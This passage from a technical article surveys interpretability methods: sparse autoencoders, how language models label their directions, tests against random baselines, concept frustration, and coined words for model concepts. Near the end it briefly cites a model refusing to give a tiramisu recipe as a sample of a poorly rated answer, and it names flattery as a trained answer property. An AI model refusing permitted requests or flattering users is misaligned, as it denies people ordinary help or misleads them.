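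CRAFT acknowledges that its method has no guarantee of a unique solution. It cites the low variation between runs in its removal and insertion tests as some reassurance, but similar scores don't imply similar directions. It also suggests sparsity constraints, which favour solutions with many zeros. In the example, preferring zeros in the amounts would select (2, 1) and (1, 2), while preferring zeros in the directions would select (1, 0) and (0, 1).

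## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of naming discovered concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into concepts using a learned dictionary that may have tens of thousands of directions, only a small fraction of which are active at once. Researchers mostly use SAEs on language models. As with NMF, somebody has to name the directions afterwards.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a list of amounts *z*, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its amount and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*:

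*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*′

The columns of *D* are the directions. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *b*′ to minimise the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the sum of the amounts. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions: "blue" (1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "blue square" (0.6, 0.8). Either 3 parts "blue" and 4 parts "square" or 5 parts "blue square" will reproduce the activations (3, 4) exactly. The first combination has a penalty of 7*λ* and the second 5*λ*, so the loss is lower with the single combined direction.

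The penalty also makes the amounts too small. With *λ* = 1, the loss is lowest at 4.5 parts "blue square" instead of 5. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest amounts for each input. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active directions than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each direction.

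SAEs differ from NMF mainly in the size of the dictionary. CRAFT typically finds 25 concepts for one class. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that has only 2,304 activations per token. In a typical setting, about 160 directions were active at a time. SAEs use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting their directions overlap. This can work if few concepts occur together.

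SAE directions can also have negative entries, so SAEs aren't limited to layers that end in a ReLU. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared SAEs with variants of NMF on four large vision models and found that SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately for the same number of active directions.

### From a direction to a label

Nobody can inspect 73,728 directions by hand, so language models usually write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure on 200 random directions from each SAE:

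1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the direction most strongly.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, describe what they share.
3. Put together 50 passages that activate the direction to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicts for each passage whether it activates the direction.

The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. The average for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE was 0.90.

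Some labels are very specific. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from earlier work, such as "Byzantine Empire", "a person named Katie or Kathryn" and "something that ends in 'it'". The Byzantine direction also responds to French and Spanish passages about the empire, which suggests that it tracks the topic rather than particular English words.

However, a label that is much too broad can still score highly, as it can in people's ratings of unit names. Suppose a direction responds only to rabbits, which appear in 0.1% of passages, and the label is "animals", which fits 5%. The label predicts correctly for all 50 activating passages and about 95% of the others, so it scores about 0.975. Yet only 2% of passages about animals activate the direction. Testing the label on passages about other animals would reveal the mistake.

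A label can also fit a direction's strongest examples but have systematic exceptions. Chanin and colleagues describe a direction for words that start with "s" that stays inactive on "short", because a separate direction for "short" activates instead. They call this feature absorption. Researchers can detect it by comparing the direction with a probe for the same concept, but only if they already suspect what the concept is.

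### Where human vocabulary returns

SAEs can discover concepts without a predefined list, but each label has to be a phrase that a person or language model can produce. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on the image model CLIP, names the directions by matching them to words from a large vocabulary, and then builds a concept bottleneck model from the named directions. The vocabulary again acts as a concept dictionary, but it is applied after discovery. Matching can return a word even when none fits well, as with the open-vocabulary labels for single units.

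*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both a human concept and an SAE direction as sets of inputs. Naming a direction then means finding a human concept that covers the same set. If a direction is active on all tigers and all cars, a search for a "tiger" direction may return it, but someone who starts from the direction would have to call it "tiger or car". On this view, the direction has one set of inputs like any other, and it is polysemantic only in the sense that human vocabulary has no single word for that set.

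A direction with a poor label still contributes to the reconstruction, but an explanation in words has to omit it or give it a misleading name. As with an unlabelled unit, the low score doesn't show why no label fits. Labels also can't describe the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, that part was 15% of the variance for a JumpReLU SAE with 160 active directions.

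### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAE directions were the network's own concepts, dictionaries of different sizes should agree on the concepts they share. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its entries can be split further. They tested whether SAEs produce such a list, mainly using SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

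First, they inserted individual directions from an SAE with 1,536 directions into one with 768. Directions whose cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they captured information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, only the larger SAE had a direction for "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs that activated this direction and 2.70 on others. The larger SAE's errors were closer together, at 2.52 and 2.23.

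Other directions in the larger dictionary overlapped with those in the smaller one. Some were narrower versions of a single direction, and others seemed to combine several, such as a direction for "blue square". For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six separate directions, two of which are active for each picture. A dictionary with all nine combinations needs only one active direction per picture, so its activations are sparser, but it contains no new information.

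Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a first one. It described each of the 49,152 directions using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for "Albert Einstein" split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for "Android operating system" split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given the descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

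This is good evidence that many directions share recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the directions. An "Einstein" direction might also overlap with "scientist" simply because texts about both continue in similar ways, even if the network stores Einstein separately. Leask and colleagues don't rule out that canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

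### The same SAE with a different random seed

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing each direction from one run with a direction from another to maximize the average cosine similarity. For a TopK SAE trained on the vision model DINOv2, the average was only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run, where its closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

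Fel and colleagues take the average cosine of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every pair had a cosine of 0.5. Barez and colleagues report more directly that often fewer than half of the directions stay the same between runs. Frequent, clear concepts tend to be more stable than rare ones.

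Archetypal SAEs reduce this variation by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Fel and colleagues report that the resulting dictionaries are about as stable as those from older methods such as NMF, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as standard SAEs.

Stable results are reproducible but not necessarily correct. If two patches have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), as in the earlier example of NMF's multiple answers, every average of them lies between those points, so an archetypal SAE could never return (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if the network used those directions. Fel and colleagues therefore also test whether the dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate artificial mixtures of images.

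### Tests with known concepts and random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

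When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

The correct directions in a real network aren't known, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. One version kept its directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's weights random. A third trained its directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B at various sparsity settings.

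| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one direction (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

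With a random encoder, about 30% of the directions still had label scores above 0.7. The concept-detection test picks the best direction for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some directions will match by chance when there are tens of thousands of them.

Of the baselines, the one with restricted directions did best, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. This leaves plenty of room for learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

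Label scores can also be high when the directions are random, because the encoder determines which passages activate a direction, and the labels describe those passages. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself matches anything in the network. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommend that new designs be required to beat these baselines.

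### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority because of disappointing results. Peng and colleagues replied that the failures came from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, and that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody thought to name.

Peng and colleagues draw their negative evidence on SAEs from two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that those using an SAE's feature values did no better than those using the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than SAEs did. Prompting and additional training also beat SAEs at steering. Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising, because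 an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from.

Movva and colleagues looked for features of news headlines that predict how many readers click. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the directions that best predicted clicks, and only then named them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful.

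Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line. Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme. The result depends on the feature being precise, because one that responded to all animals would not have revealed the plan.

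The distinction is useful, and Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes and other supervised methods for concepts that researchers can specify. But Peng and colleagues use "unknown" narrowly, for a concept that the researcher could not have picked out beforehand, even if it is a familiar one, such as surprise. Their examples show that SAEs can effectively find concepts that people already have words for, but not that they can find concepts outside that vocabulary.

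This use also depends less on whether the directions are the network's own. Once researchers have used a direction to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest attract clicks, they can label the headlines for protest and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A bad direction then wastes some effort but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. However, the test can't reveal hypotheses that the SAE missed, and an SAE trained with a different random seed might lead to others.

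### Concept frustration

Researchers can also use discovered directions to find gaps in a human concept list without naming the directions first. *Concept frustration* looks for directions whose relationships with two listed concepts are inconsistent with the relationship between those concepts.

The smallest example has two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Someone who believes the Earth is flat and knows only these two distances lacks the concept of depth, so they can't explain why going below the surface shortens both.

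Let *Z* be the similarity between the two listed concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to a discovered direction. The three form a frustrated triple if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁*S*₂)

If *Z* is −0.4 and both distances have a similarity of −0.5 to depth, the product *S*₁*S*₂ is +0.25. Its sign differs from that of *Z*, so the triple is frustrated. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest absolute value of *S*₁*S*₂ among all the directions that frustrate the pair.

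An ordinary cosine would give equal weight to parts of a direction that don't matter for the task. The method therefore trains a separate classifier on the task and calculates

similarity(*q*, *d*) = *q*ᵀ*Fd* / √(*q*ᵀ*Fq* · *d*ᵀ*Fd*)

where *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over inputs about which the classifier is uncertain. Here *p* is the predicted probability and *g* is the gradient of the classifier's output before its conversion to a probability. Only changes that affect the output count.

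In 50 simulations, this score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (*p* = 0.0054), but a score based on ordinary cosines showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.118). In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate and distorted their concept values. An ordinary network did equally well whether the missing concepts contradicted or reinforced the relationships among the listed ones.

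The tests on real data used sarcastic headlines and photographs of gulls and terns. For the headlines, the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity. For the birds, the model had concepts for white upperparts and a gull-like shape but not for a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept lowered the frustration score in both cases (*p* = 0.0488).

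That evidence is thin. Each comparison used only ten pairs of models, whose training data overlapped. The researchers also chose the missing concepts for forming frustrated triples, so the tests don't show that an analyst could identify an unknown concept this way. Frustration can occur without a logical contradiction or a missing concept. For example, the shares of a budget that go to rent, food and travel can all be negatively correlated with each other. A high score is better understood as a reason to examine a direction, and the analyst still has to work out what the direction represents.

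### New words for machine concepts

If no existing label fits a direction, researchers can coin a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues tried a simple version of their proposal by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. They used pairs of answers and trained the embedding to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely when the prompt contained the word.

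To capture which answers Gemma rates as good, the researchers had it rate its own answers and used the best and worst as pairs. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good answers. One of the "extremely not" good answers was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe. The word therefore has some effect, and people can study its meaning through the answers it produces.

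The best evidence for the objection that existing words suffice comes from a follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven properties of answers, such as brevity and flattery, and asked the model to describe each word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Replacing the words with the model's own descriptions closed 83%. But all seven properties already had plain English names, so the experiment can't show whether descriptions would work for a concept that has none.

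A new word also doesn't explain the concept it refers to. Steerling's discovered concepts already have numbers that work as names, but a reader learns nothing from "no. 501" without examples. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. The study suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, and learning them seems more important than choosing a word for them.

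The follow-up also found that models can use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "one sentence long". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Automatic labels for SAE directions could have the same problem. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, one copy of GPT-4o-mini writes the label and another tests it by making predictions from it, so a label could score well even if it misleads human readers. Asking people to make the same predictions from a sample of the labels would show how often this happens.
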